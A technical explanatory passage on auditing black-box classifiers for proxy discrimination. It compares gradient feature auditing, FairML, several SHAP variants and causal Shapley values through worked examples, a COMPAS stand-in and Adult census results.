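To obscure a numerical column such as income with respect to race, the method gives every racial group the same income distribution. This common distribution, A, is the median of the groups' distributions, calculated quantile by quantile:

F_A⁻¹(u) = median over groups x of Fₓ⁻¹(u)

Fₓ⁻¹(u) is the income at quantile u within group x. Suppose the 90th percentile is $120,000 among white applicants and $80,000 among Black applicants. An applicant at the 90th percentile of either group is assigned $100,000, the median (here, the midpoint) of the two incomes. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group. An earlier proof, which Adler and colleagues cite, shows that the median distribution requires the least total movement of values.

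This removes more than FairML's projection does, because it equalises the whole distribution, not just the average. In the commuting example, men at 10 minutes and the lower half of the women (with ties broken arbitrarily) move to 20 minutes and everyone else moves to 40, which makes commuting time independent of sex.

The categories of a feature such as occupation have no order, so the method uses the share of each group that falls in each category. For each category, it takes the median of the groups' shares, then reassigns as few people as possible to reach those medians. If the feature to be removed is a number, such as age, the method first divides it into ranges and treats each range as a group.

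The word "gradient" refers to partial removal. The auditor can move each group's distribution part of the way, on a scale from 0 (the original data) to 1 (full removal). Adler and colleagues used steps of 0.1 and plotted the model's accuracy at each one. Their software, *Sample Implementation of Gradient Feature Auditing (GFA)*, uses ten steps by default.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a feature's influence when the model itself is inaccurate. For classifiers trained on the credit records of 1,000 Germans, the accuracy curves were so noisy that the ranking of features looked arbitrary. Adler and colleagues therefore also measure consistency, the share of the model's original predictions that stay the same on the altered data. It always starts at 100%, and on the German data it fell smoothly. Consistency seems the better choice for a discrimination audit because it doesn't require true outcomes,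 which an outside auditor often lacks, and because it counts every changed prediction, whereas gains and losses in accuracy can cancel out. It doesn't show which group benefited, so the auditor still has to examine the changed decisions by group.

A high removal score does not prove wrongdoing. In the moving company example, removing gender gives men and women the same distribution of lifting ability, which changes many hiring decisions. Gender therefore gets a high removal score, although it scored zero in the single-feature test. Both scores are correct, because the company doesn't use gender directly but does use lifting ability, which differs between men and women. Neither test can determine whether the job requires heavy lifting.

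For a fuller comparison, suppose the imaginary bank's auditor has columns for race, postcode and interest in the loan, and measures the share of decisions that change. When removing race, the auditor also obscures the race column itself, in case the model uses it.

| The bank approves | Randomise race only | Randomise postcode only | Remove race from all columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| applicants recorded as white | 50% | 0% | 50% |
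| w1 and w2 (redlining) | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| w1 and b1 (harmless) | 0% | 50% | 0% to 50% |
| keen from w1 and w2, reluctant from b1 and b2 (disguised) | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Removing race detects all three discriminatory rules, including the disguised one, where the group gap is zero. It can also flag the harmless rule. To give both races the same mix of postcodes, the method has to move half of the white applicants into Black postcodes and half of the Black applicants into white ones. It treats all these moves as equally large, so it may move people from w1 to b1 and from w2 to b2, which changes no decisions, or from w1 to b2 and from w2 to b1, which changes the decision for everyone it moves. The auditor could avoid this by describing each postcode with a number, such as its distance from the city centre, because the method preserves people's ranks in numerical columns.

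### A check with known copies

Adler and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they knew which columns were proxies. They created 6,000 rows, half in each of two classes, and the row number alone determined the class. Column A was the row number, B was twice the row number and C was its negative, so any one of the three determines the other two. They added a column of random numbers and a column with the same value in every row.

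They then trained two classifiers, a decision tree and a support vector machine (SVM). The tree used only a cut-off on column A, whereas the SVM separates the classes with a boundary that can draw on all the columns. Both were always right on the original data, so accuracy and consistency were the same. For comparison, Adler and colleagues ran a single-feature test by Henelius and colleagues that randomises columns. The table gives the share of predictions that stayed the same, so a lower number means more influence.

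| Model and test | A | B | C | Random column | Constant column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, single-feature test | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Decision tree, removal test | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| SVM, single-feature test | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| SVM, removal test | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

For the tree, the single-feature test correctly shows that the model uses only A. If B were race and A were postcode, the auditor would see no influence from race. The removal test gives B and C almost the same score as A, because removing either also removes the information in A.

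The SVM results show a less obvious problem with single-feature tests. Randomising one of the three columns leaves two intact copies, so most predictions stay the same and each column looks unimportant, although together the columns fully determine the predictions. The removal test gives all three a score of 0.50, the same as guessing.

Removing the random column changed 3% or 4% of the predictions, even though the column has no real connection with A. Adler and colleagues explain that an overfitted model could learn from such a column because each random number identifies a row. But this tree reads only A, so the change must come from small chance differences in A between ranges of the random column. Auditors should therefore compare the score for a protected attribute with the score for a column of random numbers before treating a small effect as real.

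*Auditing black-box models for indirect influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, tested whether it matters that the audited model learned from unaltered data. Models retrained on obscured data gave similar final scores. At intermediate levels of removal, though, the retrained tree switched to whichever column was still informative, which the fixed tree could not do. This is good evidence that the method works as intended, but the check was easier than real cases, where proxies are rarely perfect copies and several may each carry part of the information.

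### Auditing a stand-in for COMPAS

The best-known demonstration of FairML was on COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts in several American states have used its scores when deciding bail and sentences. The news organisation ProPublica collected the scores and criminal records of about 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk.

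Nobody outside the company could query COMPAS, so Fast Forward Labs trained a logistic regression on ProPublica's data to imitate its scores and ran FairML on that model. FairML gave prior offences the highest score, 0.36. Being African American came second, just ahead of reoffending within two years (both 0.23), and being under 25 came fourth (0.15). According to the blog post, ProPublica's own regression had ranked being African American behind age, being Native American and past recidivism. Fast Forward Labs concluded that accounting for correlations between the inputs strengthened the claim of bias.

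The change in rank is weak evidence that FairML detected indirect influence. A regression coefficient measures the effect of a characteristic on someone who has it, while FairML's score is an average over everyone, so a rare characteristic can have a large coefficient and a tiny score. Being Native American, for example, ranked high in the regression but scored only 0.0005 in FairML. The African American column may have risen partly because many defendants were African American.

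More importantly, the audit tested a stand-in for COMPAS, not COMPAS itself. One of the stand-in's most influential inputs was whether the person reoffended in the two years after receiving the score. COMPAS cannot have used this information, because it did not exist yet. The stand-in also received race as an input, so its dependence on race shows at most that COMPAS scores are associated with race after accounting for the other columns in ProPublica's data, not that COMPAS uses race as an input. Fast Forward Labs acknowledged that firm conclusions would require access to COMPAS.

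Adler and colleagues show that the measured influence of race can depend heavily on the choice of stand-in. Using ten features of 6,172 people from the same data, they trained a decision tree and an SVM to predict whether COMPAS had rated each person a low, medium or high risk. Both were right 63% of the time. Removing race lowered the tree's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the SVM's by only 6. The two models reproduced the scores equally well but differed fourfold in how much they relied on racial information, and it is impossible to tell from the data which is closer to COMPAS. The tutorial slides *Auditing Black Box Models* state that every influence score is relative to one fixed model.

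Adler and colleagues also built a third stand-in from 69 readable if-then rules, 36 of which mentioned race. They replaced features in each rule with obscured versions wherever this barely reduced the rule's quality. Only 18 rules then still mentioned race, but 50 still used information that might carry racial influence. Counting the rules that mention race would have been misleading, because some mentions made little difference and many rules that never mentioned race may have relied on proxies. The example illustrates proxies well, but its findings about COMPAS are as uncertain as those from the other stand-ins.

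### Information hidden in combinations

Both removal tests process one column at a time, so they can leave some influence behind. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee the removal of all influence.

Suppose an auditor has two yes-or-no columns, one for renting a home and one for having a prepaid phone. Every white applicant has either both or neither, and every Black applicant has exactly one. Half of each group rents, and half of each group has a prepaid phone, so the two columns together reveal an applicant's race even though neither reveals anything about it alone. Gradient feature auditing changes neither column, because each column's distribution is already the same in the two groups. FairML's basic projection also changes neither, because neither correlates with race.

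Suppose a bank approves everyone who has both or neither. It approves all the white applicants and none of the Black ones, but removing race with either method changes no decisions. These two columns are a pure case of what Sharma calls a complex proxy. Real data are unlikely to be so neat, but partial versions are plausible because flexible models are good at finding combinations of features. Comparing the two groups' approval rates on the unaltered records would reveal the disparity, which is a strong reason not to rely on a removal test alone.

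The auditor can also check whether the altered data meets the definition of obscured by training a classifier to predict race from all the altered columns together. If the classifier does better than chance, the columns still contain information about race, and the score probably understates its influence. A low score is then unreliable. A later method, the disentangled influence audit, tries to address this problem by separating the protected attribute from all the other columns jointly.

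### Inputs that describe nobody

Altering records can produce people who could not exist. Fast Forward Labs point out that few 16-year-olds have doctorates, but changing age without changing education creates them. Shuffling sex in the Adult data creates female husbands, as interventional SHAP does.

Removal tests also change related columns, partly in response to this problem, but they don't solve it. The projection above gave one applicant a negative income, and it turns yes-or-no columns into fractions. Gradient feature auditing keeps each column within a plausible range but can produce implausible combinations. It alters the two education columns of the Adult data separately, so one person might end up with a doctorate in one column and the number for high school in the other.

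Training constrains a model's behaviour only where there are data. Two models can make the same decision about every real applicant but get different scores for age because they differ on 16-year-olds with doctorates. Part of a score may therefore reflect how a model responds to combinations of inputs that no real applicant has. The problem is milder for linear models, which respond to a change in an input in the same way everywhere. It is worse for decision trees and neural networks, whose output for combinations missing from the training data can be almost arbitrary.

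Partial removal offers some protection because, at a level of 0.1 or 0.2, numerical values have moved only a little and most people keep their original categories. If decisions start to change at these levels, the model is probably responding to differences between real people. If they change only near full removal, the auditor should check whether the altered records still resemble anyone in the data. A change near full removal may still be genuine, since a decision tree's output doesn't change until a value crosses one of the tree's cut-offs.

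## Why the scores disagree about the same model

Three methods can give the same model scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 for the same protected attribute, even when every calculation is correct. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how.

Let Z be the protected attribute, equal to +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half. The model has two inputs. One is a proxy for Z:

P = 0.8Z + 0.6e

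Here e is random noise with a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). The other input, S, is also standard normal, and Z, e and S are independent of one another. The model is

f = 2P + S

We can think of f as a credit score, Z as race and P as a number that describes the applicant's postcode. Z is not an input to the model. The weights 0.8 and 0.6 give P a standard deviation of 1, which makes later comparisons easier.

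### One model, several scores

P averages 0.8 in the first group and −0.8 in the second, while S averages 0 in both. The average credit score is therefore 1.6 in the first group and −1.6 in the second. This gap of 3.2 is large, since the standard deviation of f is only about 2.2.

Interventional SHAP and permutation importance both give Z a score of zero, as they do for any column that a model doesn't use. Interventional SHAP gives P a value of 2P and S a value of S.

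For conditional SHAP, the auditor adds Z to the analysis as an extra column. We can ignore S, which is independent of the other columns and simply adds to the output. The expected outputs are

v(∅) = 0, v({Z}) = 1.6Z, v({P}) = 2P, v({P, Z}) = 2P

With two features there are two orders, so

score of Z = ½(1.6Z − 0) + ½(2P − 2P) = 0.8Z

score of P = ½(2P − 0) + ½(2P − 1.6Z) = 2P − 0.8Z

Z gets credit only when it comes first, because it adds nothing once P is known. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves the general version, that if a model uses B but not R, the conditional SHAP value of R is half the difference between the model's average output for people with that value of R and its average output for everyone.

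The factor of one half comes from Shapley's averaging, not from the model. If the auditor adds a duplicate of P to the table, Z comes first in only a third of the orders and its score falls to about 0.53Z, even though the model and the applicants are unchanged. The size of a conditional score is therefore a poor measure of how much of the gap arises through proxies.

The removal tests alter P itself. FairML's projection divides the average of Z × P, which is 0.8, by the average of Z × Z, which is 1, and so replaces P with P − 0.8Z. Gradient feature auditing matches quantiles instead. P is normal in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.6 and a mean of 0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other. The method moves both groups to the distribution halfway between them, which is normal around 0 with the same spread, and keeps each person's rank within their group. This also gives P − 0.8Z. Adler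 and colleagues prove this for any two groups of equal size with normal values and the same spread, and show that a standard test for a difference in averages then finds none.

After removal, the output is

2(P − 0.8Z) + S = f − 1.6Z

Everyone in the favoured group loses 1.6 points and everyone in the other group gains 1.6, which closes the gap. So interventional SHAP correctly assigns Z zero, because the model does not use that column, and the removal tests correctly give 1.6, because the information in Z changes each person's score by that amount.

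The same pattern appears in real data. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a fairness tool for software developers, trained a neural network on the Adult data. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564, where 1 would mean equal rates. The paper interprets this as a sign that race acts through correlated features. That is plausible, but a direct effect on a small minority could also produce a small average score, and most people in the Adult data are white. Changing only the race entry for people in the minority groups would help to distinguish between these explanations.

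Conditional scores also depend on the population. Suppose the relationship is reversed in another city, with P = −0.8Z + 0.6e. Z's score for the same model is then −0.8Z. Mohseni and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen to any unused feature and count them as a failure, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn which features a malware detector uses. For a discrimination audit the reversal is correct, because the model favours the other group in the second city. An audit's results for one city's applicants therefore can't be assumed to hold for another's.

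### A high score does not identify a proxy

If P is instead a standard normal variable independent of Z, and the model stays the same, the gap disappears, the conditional score of Z is zero, and the removal tests change nothing.

The global importance of P is nearly the same whether or not P is the proxy. It is the average size of 2P, which is about 1.70 when P is the proxy and 1.60 when it isn't. The difference comes from the shape of P's distribution, which has two overlapping humps instead of one when P is the proxy, and not from anything about Z. Permutation importance doesn't change at all. Giving each person somebody else's P changes the output by twice the difference between the two values, and the average square of that change is 8 in both cases.

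An auditor who has only a bar chart of global importance can't tell a model with a gap of 3.2 from one with no gap, just as they couldn't tell the bank's redlining rule from its harmless one.

### Proxies whose effects cancel

Suppose instead that the model reads two proxies that point in opposite directions:

P₁ = 0.8Z + 0.6e₁ and P₂ = −0.8Z + 0.6e₂

f = 2P₁ + 2P₂ + S = 1.2e₁ + 1.2e₂ + S

The terms in Z cancel, so the output has the same distribution in both groups. The table compares the three versions of the model. The last row gives the average size of the change in a person's output.

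| | P is a proxy | P is unrelated to Z | Two proxies cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group gap | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Importance of Z, interventional SHAP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Importance of P (or of each proxy), interventional SHAP | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| Importance of Z, conditional SHAP | 0.80 | 0 | about 0.10 |
| Change in output when removing Z | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

The removal tests subtract 0.8Z from P₁ and add 0.8Z to P₂, which leaves every person's output unchanged. Conditional SHAP gives Z a small score because, when only one proxy is known, knowing Z helps predict the other. In a single-feature test that measures the group gap, randomising P₁ opens a gap of 3.2 in favour of the group with Z = −1, and randomising P₂ opens an equal gap in favour of the other group.

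It is debatable whether this model discriminates. Its output carries no information about Z, unlike that of the imaginary bank's disguised rule, which sorted people by race even though approval rates were equal. But the model rewards one group through P₁ and penalises it through P₂. These effects balance, but a lender that drops P₂ for an unrelated reason will create a gap of 3.2.

### A proxy that the job requires

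P has been a postcode so far. If f were a hiring score and P were a skill the job requires, as lifting ability may be for the moving company, all the numbers above would stay the same, but the employer might have a good reason to use P.

Sharma gives the example of credit history length in lending, which helps predict repayment but can also be a proxy for age. US lending law restricts decisions based on age. A removal test for age would flag any model that relies on credit history length.

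Records of how people actually performed seem like the obvious way to settle the matter, but FairML's published score makes poor use of them. Adebayo and Kagal measure the absolute change in the model's error when a feature is removed. Consider three possible truths about the job, with the same model f = 2P + S each time:

| What determines performance | Mean squared error before removing Z | Error after removing Z | FairML's score |
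|---|---|---|---|
| 2P + S (the skill itself) | 0 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 1.6Z + S (something tied to group membership, which P only reveals) | 1.44 | 4.00 | 2.56 |
| 2(P − 0.8Z) + S (the skill, which P overstates for one group and understates for the other) | 2.56 | 0 | 2.56 |

The score is 2.56 whether P is a fair measure of skill, only a stand-in for Z, or a biased test. Keeping the sign of the change would identify the biased test, because removal improves the predictions in that case, but it would not distinguish the other two. A regression of performance on both P and Z would distinguish all three. Its coefficients for P and Z would be 2 and 0 if P is a fair measure of skill, 0 and 1.6 if P is only a stand-in, and 2 and −1.6 if the test is biased.

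The US Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy depends on this distinction. According to Sharma, it counts a feature as a proxy only if the feature predicts the outcome solely because of its association with the group, which fits only the case where P is a stand-in. Sharma objects that this ties the label to one prediction task and ignores how much the feature reveals about group membership in general. The recorded outcomes can also be biased. If supervisors rate one group unfairly, a biased model will look accurate when judged against their ratings. Similarly, models trained on Ceccon and colleagues' relabelled census records learned a bias that wasn't in the original data.

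In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) argues that SHAP can show that a model relies on an applicant's debt-to-income ratio, but not whether that ratio is a legitimate sign of risk or reflects past inequality. He tries to separate the part of a racial gap in mortgage denial rates that operates through applicants' finances from the part that doesn't. The gap was 7.9 percentage points among 89,465 applications in New York State in 2022. He estimates that about 77% of it operated through finances, and he calls the other 23% a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

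That bound may not hold. The calculation compares applicants of different races with the same recorded finances, which isolates the effect of race only if nothing unmeasured affects both their finances and the lender's decision. Rajamanickam's causal diagram includes such factors, among them inherited wealth and neighbourhood disinvestment. He argues that his method tolerates them, but his proof treats the average decision for applicants with given finances as the decision those finances would cause, and this step fails when such factors exist.

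### When the protected attribute's own score is a valid test

Some researchers have treated the protected attribute's SHAP value as a direct test of equal outcomes. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) equates demographic parity (the model's output is statistically independent of the protected attribute) with a negligible average SHAP value for that attribute. This test fails in the worked example, where the score is zero but the gap is 3.2.

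Section 4.3 of Antonio Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, sets out when the test works. The section reproduces a paper he wrote with others, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), *Beyond Demographic Parity*. Lemma 4.1 concerns a linear model in which Z is one of the inputs, takes more than one value, and all the inputs are independent of one another. Three statements are then equivalent:

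1. The SHAP value of Z is zero for everyone.
2. The model's output is independent of Z.
3. The SHAP values of all the features, taken together, are independent of Z.

In such a linear model, the SHAP value of Z is its coefficient times the difference between Z and its average. This value is zero for everyone only if the coefficient is zero. Because the other inputs carry no information about Z, the output is also independent of Z exactly when the coefficient is zero.

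Both conditions matter. The model f = Z × S, with Z and S as before, is not linear. Its output is standard normal in both groups, so demographic parity holds, but the SHAP value of Z is ½ZS, which is almost never zero. When a nonlinear model has independent inputs, a score of zero for everyone still guarantees equal outcomes, but a nonzero score no longer implies that they are unequal.

The test is guaranteed to work only when every input is independent of the protected attribute, which rules out most audits. Under that condition no input can be a proxy, so the guarantee doesn't cover any model that discriminates by proxy.

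Conditional SHAP avoids the error in the worked example, but Example 4.1 in the thesis shows that it doesn't solve the problem. Let X be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let Z = X², and let the model be f = X. Z is therefore 1 or 4, and anyone who sees the output can work out which. Interventional SHAP gives Z a score of zero, as usual. Conditional SHAP gives it half the average of X among people with the same value of Z, which is also zero because −1 cancels 1 and −2 cancels 2.

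The difference between the groups' average outputs is also zero, but their spreads differ. Whether this harms anyone depends on the lender's approval threshold. If the lender approves scores above 0, it approves half of each group. If it approves only scores above 1.5, it approves half of the people with Z = 4 and nobody with Z = 1. An auditor who applies conditional SHAP to the approvals instead of the raw scores will find the problem, because Z then gets +0.125 for people with Z = 4 and −0.125 for the rest.

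FairML's projection also misses the dependence. The products of Z and X, which are 4 × (−2), 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 and 4 × 2, add up to zero, so the projection leaves X unchanged. Adding the logarithm, powers or other functions of Z doesn't help, because Z has only two values. Products of feature pairs, which Adebayo's thesis adds to the list, do change X. But subtracting X's projection onto Z × X leaves values of about 0.74 in size where Z = 1 and 0.09 where Z = 4, so Z can still be recovered perfectly from them.

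Gradient feature auditing does catch it. Matching the quantiles of the two groups moves −1 and −2 to −1.5, and 1 and 2 to 1.5. You can't work out anyone's Z from the result, and everyone's output changes by 0.5. The two removal tests agreed in the worked example only because the groups there differed in nothing but their averages.

Lemma 4.2 offers a safer way to use SHAP. If the SHAP values of all the features, taken together, are independent of Z, then so is the model's output. This follows from efficiency, because a person's SHAP values plus a constant add up to the prediction, and a sum of values that are jointly independent of Z is also independent of Z. The lemma doesn't require linearity or independent inputs, and it holds for both versions of SHAP. So if the output depends on Z, the SHAP values, taken together, must depend on Z too. In the worked example, this dependence appears in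 the values for P, which average +1.6 in one group and −1.6 in the other.

However, the auditor has to compare the SHAP values jointly. The thesis gives the example of two fair coins, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1, with f = X₁ − X₂ and Z recording whether the coins match. Each coin's SHAP value is independent of Z, but the output is 0 exactly when the coins match. Comparing the groups one feature at a time would therefore find no difference. The authors' test, the Equal Treatment Inspector, uses the joint comparison.

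The converse of Lemma 4.2 is false because the effects of different inputs can cancel. Mougan and colleagues call this Yule's effect and illustrate it with a model that adds two inputs. In one group the first input is usually near −2 and the second near 2, and in the other group the values are reversed, so the sums have the same distribution. (Their derivation subtracts each group's own average from the inputs. SHAP with background data from both groups subtracts the overall average, which is 0, so the groups' SHAP values differ even more than the derivation implies.) They regard this as unequal treatment despite the equal outcomes. Their definition of equal treatment is stricter than demographic parity, and an employer could fail it just because men and women tend to qualify for a job in different ways.

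### What causal Shapley values add

Conditional SHAP treats every correlation alike. Tom Heskes and colleagues, in *Causal Shapley Values*, replace it with a calculation that takes account of what causes what outside the computer:

v(K) = E[ f(X) | do(X_K = x_K) ]

K is the set of known features. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting those features to the person's values and letting the consequences follow, instead of looking up people who have those values. Setting the season to winter lowers the temperature, for example, but setting the temperature to freezing doesn't change the season.

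"Causal Shapley Values" (Heskes et al., 2020) compares two attribution methods on a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13 °C and the predictions were similar. Interventional SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also gave credit to the season, so their explanations for the two days differed, because 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December.

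Like ours, their theoretical example is a linear model that uses only one of two correlated features. Z's score depends on why Z and P are correlated. The "asymmetric" calculation, an idea from *Asymmetric Shapley values*, uses only feature orders in which causes come before their effects.

| Why Z and P are correlated | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
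| Z affects P | 0 | 0.8Z | 0.8Z | 1.6Z |
| P affects Z | 0 | 0.8Z | 0 | 0 |
| Something else affects both | 0 | 0.8Z | 0 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 0.8Z | 0.8Z | 0.8Z |

If Z affects P, the asymmetric version attributes the whole effect to Z, so Z's scores for the two groups differ by 3.2, the full gap.

The method can also split each score into a direct part, from changing the feature's own entry, and an indirect part, from the resulting changes in other features. This helps distinguish between reading the race entry and redlining by postcode, which produced identical conditional SHAP scores for the imaginary bank. If race affects where people live, race gets 0.5 under the rule that reads it, all direct, and postcode gets 0. Under redlining, race and postcode each get 0.25, and race's score is entirely indirect.

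Someone has to supply the causal assumptions. All four explanations in the table fit the same data on Z and P, so no amount of data on those two columns can show which is right. Heskes and colleagues accept that a complete causal model is hardly realistic, so they ask the user only to put the features into a partial causal order and, for features with the same place in the order, to decide whether their correlation comes from a common cause or from mutual influence. The software then estimates the distribution of the features, which the researchers assumed to be jointly normal, an awkward assumption for categorical columns such as sex or occupation.

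How to explain the correlation between race and postcode is contentious. If landlords and estate agents treat people differently because of their race, race affects postcode. But people also tend to live near where they grew up, and their parents' race affected both that and their own race, so the correlation partly has a common cause. An auditor who picks the common-cause explanation will give race a score of zero even in a model that redlines. The group gap and the removal tests avoid this problem because they need no causal assumptions.

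Asymmetric scores are especially sensitive to the auditor's causal assumptions. Heskes and colleagues show that declaring one feature a cause of another can change the scores even if the first has no effect on the second. Their example has the same structure as the bank's disguised rule, under which an approved applicant's postcode and interest each get 0.25. If the auditor declares that postcode affects interest, postcode's score drops to 0 and interest's rises to 0.5, although the two features are independent. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, found several other counter-intuitive results. They identify one class of models for which the method behaves well, those that add up a separate function of each feature. This class includes our f = 2P + S but not the disguised rule.

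An auditor can also choose the order to reflect a judgment about which influences are justified. *Asymmetric Shapley values* adopts a definition under which a model is unfair if a protected attribute influences its output other than through "resolving variables", features whose use the auditor accepts. Z gets zero if P is a required skill and the calculation reveals it before Z, but 1.6Z if P is a postcode and Z comes first. This is a sensible way to record the auditor's decision, but because the score depends on that decision, it can't be evidence for it.

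Newer work tries to improve the calculation or to reduce what the user must supply. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that the symmetric causal version sets features like P to values that make little sense without their causes, while the asymmetric one gives a cause no credit for working in combination with its effects. Their alternative divides the credit among the arrows of the causal diagram instead of the features, but it needs the diagram. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the diagram from data with the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal arrows from patterns of statistical independence. With only Z, P and S, that algorithm could establish that Z and P are connected but not which way the arrow points, and the score depends on that direction. It is still unclear how much damage a wrong diagram does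 in practice, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), which speeds up a closely related calculation, leaves the question to future work.

### What each pattern of disagreement supports

An auditor who runs several methods will often get conflicting scores and can learn from how they conflict. The table applies only when there is enough data to rule out chance differences. "Removing Z" means gradient feature auditing unless the entry names the projection.

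| Pattern | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP gives Z a nonzero score | The model reads Z | Who gains, and whether proxies add to the effect |
| Interventional SHAP gives Z zero, but there is a group gap and removing Z closes it | Information about Z reaches the output through other inputs | Whether those inputs are justified |
| Interventional SHAP gives Z zero, but conditional SHAP does not | The model uses something correlated with Z in this population | How large the effect is, and what causes the correlation |
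| P has a high importance, but there is no group gap and removing Z changes nothing | The model relies on P, with no sign that P acts as a proxy | Whether P reveals Z in combination with other inputs |
| No group gap, but removing Z changes many outputs | The model sorts people by Z in a way that averages out, as under the disguised rule | Whether the test caused the changes itself by reassigning categories arbitrarily |
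| No group gap and removing Z changes nothing, but randomising one proxy opens a gap | Proxies with opposite effects cancel | Whether equal outcomes are enough |
| Conditional SHAP and the projection both give Z zero, but matching quantiles changes outputs | The groups differ in spread or shape, not in average | Which group loses, which depends on the cut-off for approval |
| There is a group gap, but removing Z changes nothing | Combinations of columns reveal Z, and the test missed them | Which columns are involved |
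| Interventional SHAP gives Z a nonzero score, but there is no group gap | The model reads Z, and its effects offset each other or depend on other inputs | Whether some people within each group are worse off because of Z |

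## What the methods found on census data

In the worked example, simple arithmetic showed how much of the group gap came through the proxy, but census experiments have no known correct answer to compare the scores against. Researchers can see where the methods disagree about real columns, and sometimes why, but they have to judge from indirect evidence which score is right. If the model receives the protected attribute, a removal score for sex or race also mixes direct use of that attribute with indirect influence through proxies.

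### Sex and race in one decision tree

Adler and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult data with all 14 attributes, including sex and race. They used the standard test records to compare gradient feature auditing with Henelius and colleagues' single-feature test. The table shows the share of predictions that stayed the same under each test for ten of the 14 features, so a lower number means more influence. The last column shows how well two other tree-based models could predict each feature from the remaining ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

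| Feature | Single-feature test | Removal test | Predictable from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gains | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.21 |
| Education (category) | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| Education (number) | 0.92 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| Capital losses | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Age | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.68 |
| Marital status | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| Survey weight | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.15 to 0.22 |
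| Relationship | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| Sex | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Race | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.23 to 0.25 |

Randomising the sex or race entry changed almost no predictions, so the tree made little or no direct use of either. Removing information about sex from all the columns changed 13% of predictions, and doing the same for race changed 8%, but sex and race still ranked 13th and 14th of the 14 features in this test. An auditor who looked only at the ranking would probably have cleared the model on both tests.

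The education columns provide the best evidence that the removal test works on real data. One is a numerical copy of the other, so removing either should have the same effect, and both score 0.65. The single-feature test gives them 0.98 and 0.92 because it leaves one copy intact. Marital status and relationship overlap less. The removal test gives them similar scores (0.82 and 0.84), whereas the single-feature test ranks marital status as the most influential feature and relationship close to the bottom.

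Quantitative Input Influence, the method of Datta, Sen and Zick, produced a similar split on a different model of the same data. Marital status ranked first, relationship third and sex ninth. Relationship scored less than half as high as marital status, and sex scored less than half as high as relationship. Adler and colleagues object that these scores do not reflect the three features' shared influence. That is true, but the method measures direct influence, so it should give sex a low score if the model mostly uses marital status.

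### Removal scores that are too large

Some of the removal scores in the table are hard to explain by proxies. For example, the other columns barely predict capital gains, so removing that column should change nearly the same share of predictions as randomising it. Instead, removing it changes 44% of predictions, compared with only 6% for randomising.

With capital gains removed, the tree was right only 55% of the time. About 76% of people in the data are low earners, so a model that calls everyone a low earner is right 76% of the time, and random guesses in the correct proportions are right about 63% of the time. Losing information should not make the tree less accurate than random guessing, so the altered records probably led it to mistake many low earners for high earners.

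A likely cause is that the method takes the median across ranges of the removed variable and counts each range once, however few people it contains. Most people have no capital gains and fall into a single range. The other ranges contain small numbers of investors, who tend to be older and better educated. The median is therefore close to the investors' values, and the method changes most people's records to match.

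The same problem could affect race. About 85% of the people in the Adult data are white, but they count as only one of five racial groups when the method takes the median. The method may therefore alter most white people's records substantially, which may account for some of the 8% of predictions that changed. Sex is less vulnerable because it has only two groups, so the median is the midpoint between them.

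The survey weight, which is the number of people a record represents, has no obvious bearing on income. Yet removing it changed 17% of predictions, compared with 13% for sex. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the method splits the weight into many ranges and sex has only two values. A better benchmark would be a random column with two values in the same proportions as men and women. Without that benchmark, the 13% for sex is reasonable evidence of indirect influence but a poor estimate of its size.

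Adler and colleagues also compared the removal test with a measure of direct influence. They fitted a second decision tree to each model's predictions and counted how often each feature lay on the path to a decision. Across three datasets, the two rankings had only a moderate correlation of 0.41, which the researchers describe as a close match. For the Adult tree, the features that departed most from the overall pattern were marital status, education, race, age and capital gains. Adler and colleagues suggest that the other columns can reconstruct these features, but their figures support this only for marital status, education and age.

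The results also depended on the model. Race had little influence on accuracy in the tree, a support vector machine or a simple neural network. Removing age had a large effect on accuracy in the support vector machine and the neural network, and a much smaller one in the tree. Partly removing some features raised the neural network's accuracy, which is another reason to measure changes in predictions rather than accuracy.

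### The disentangled influence audit

Both removal tests described so far alter one column at a time. *Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a method that separates the protected attribute from all the other columns together, then applies SHAP. Three of the five researchers had also worked on gradient feature auditing.

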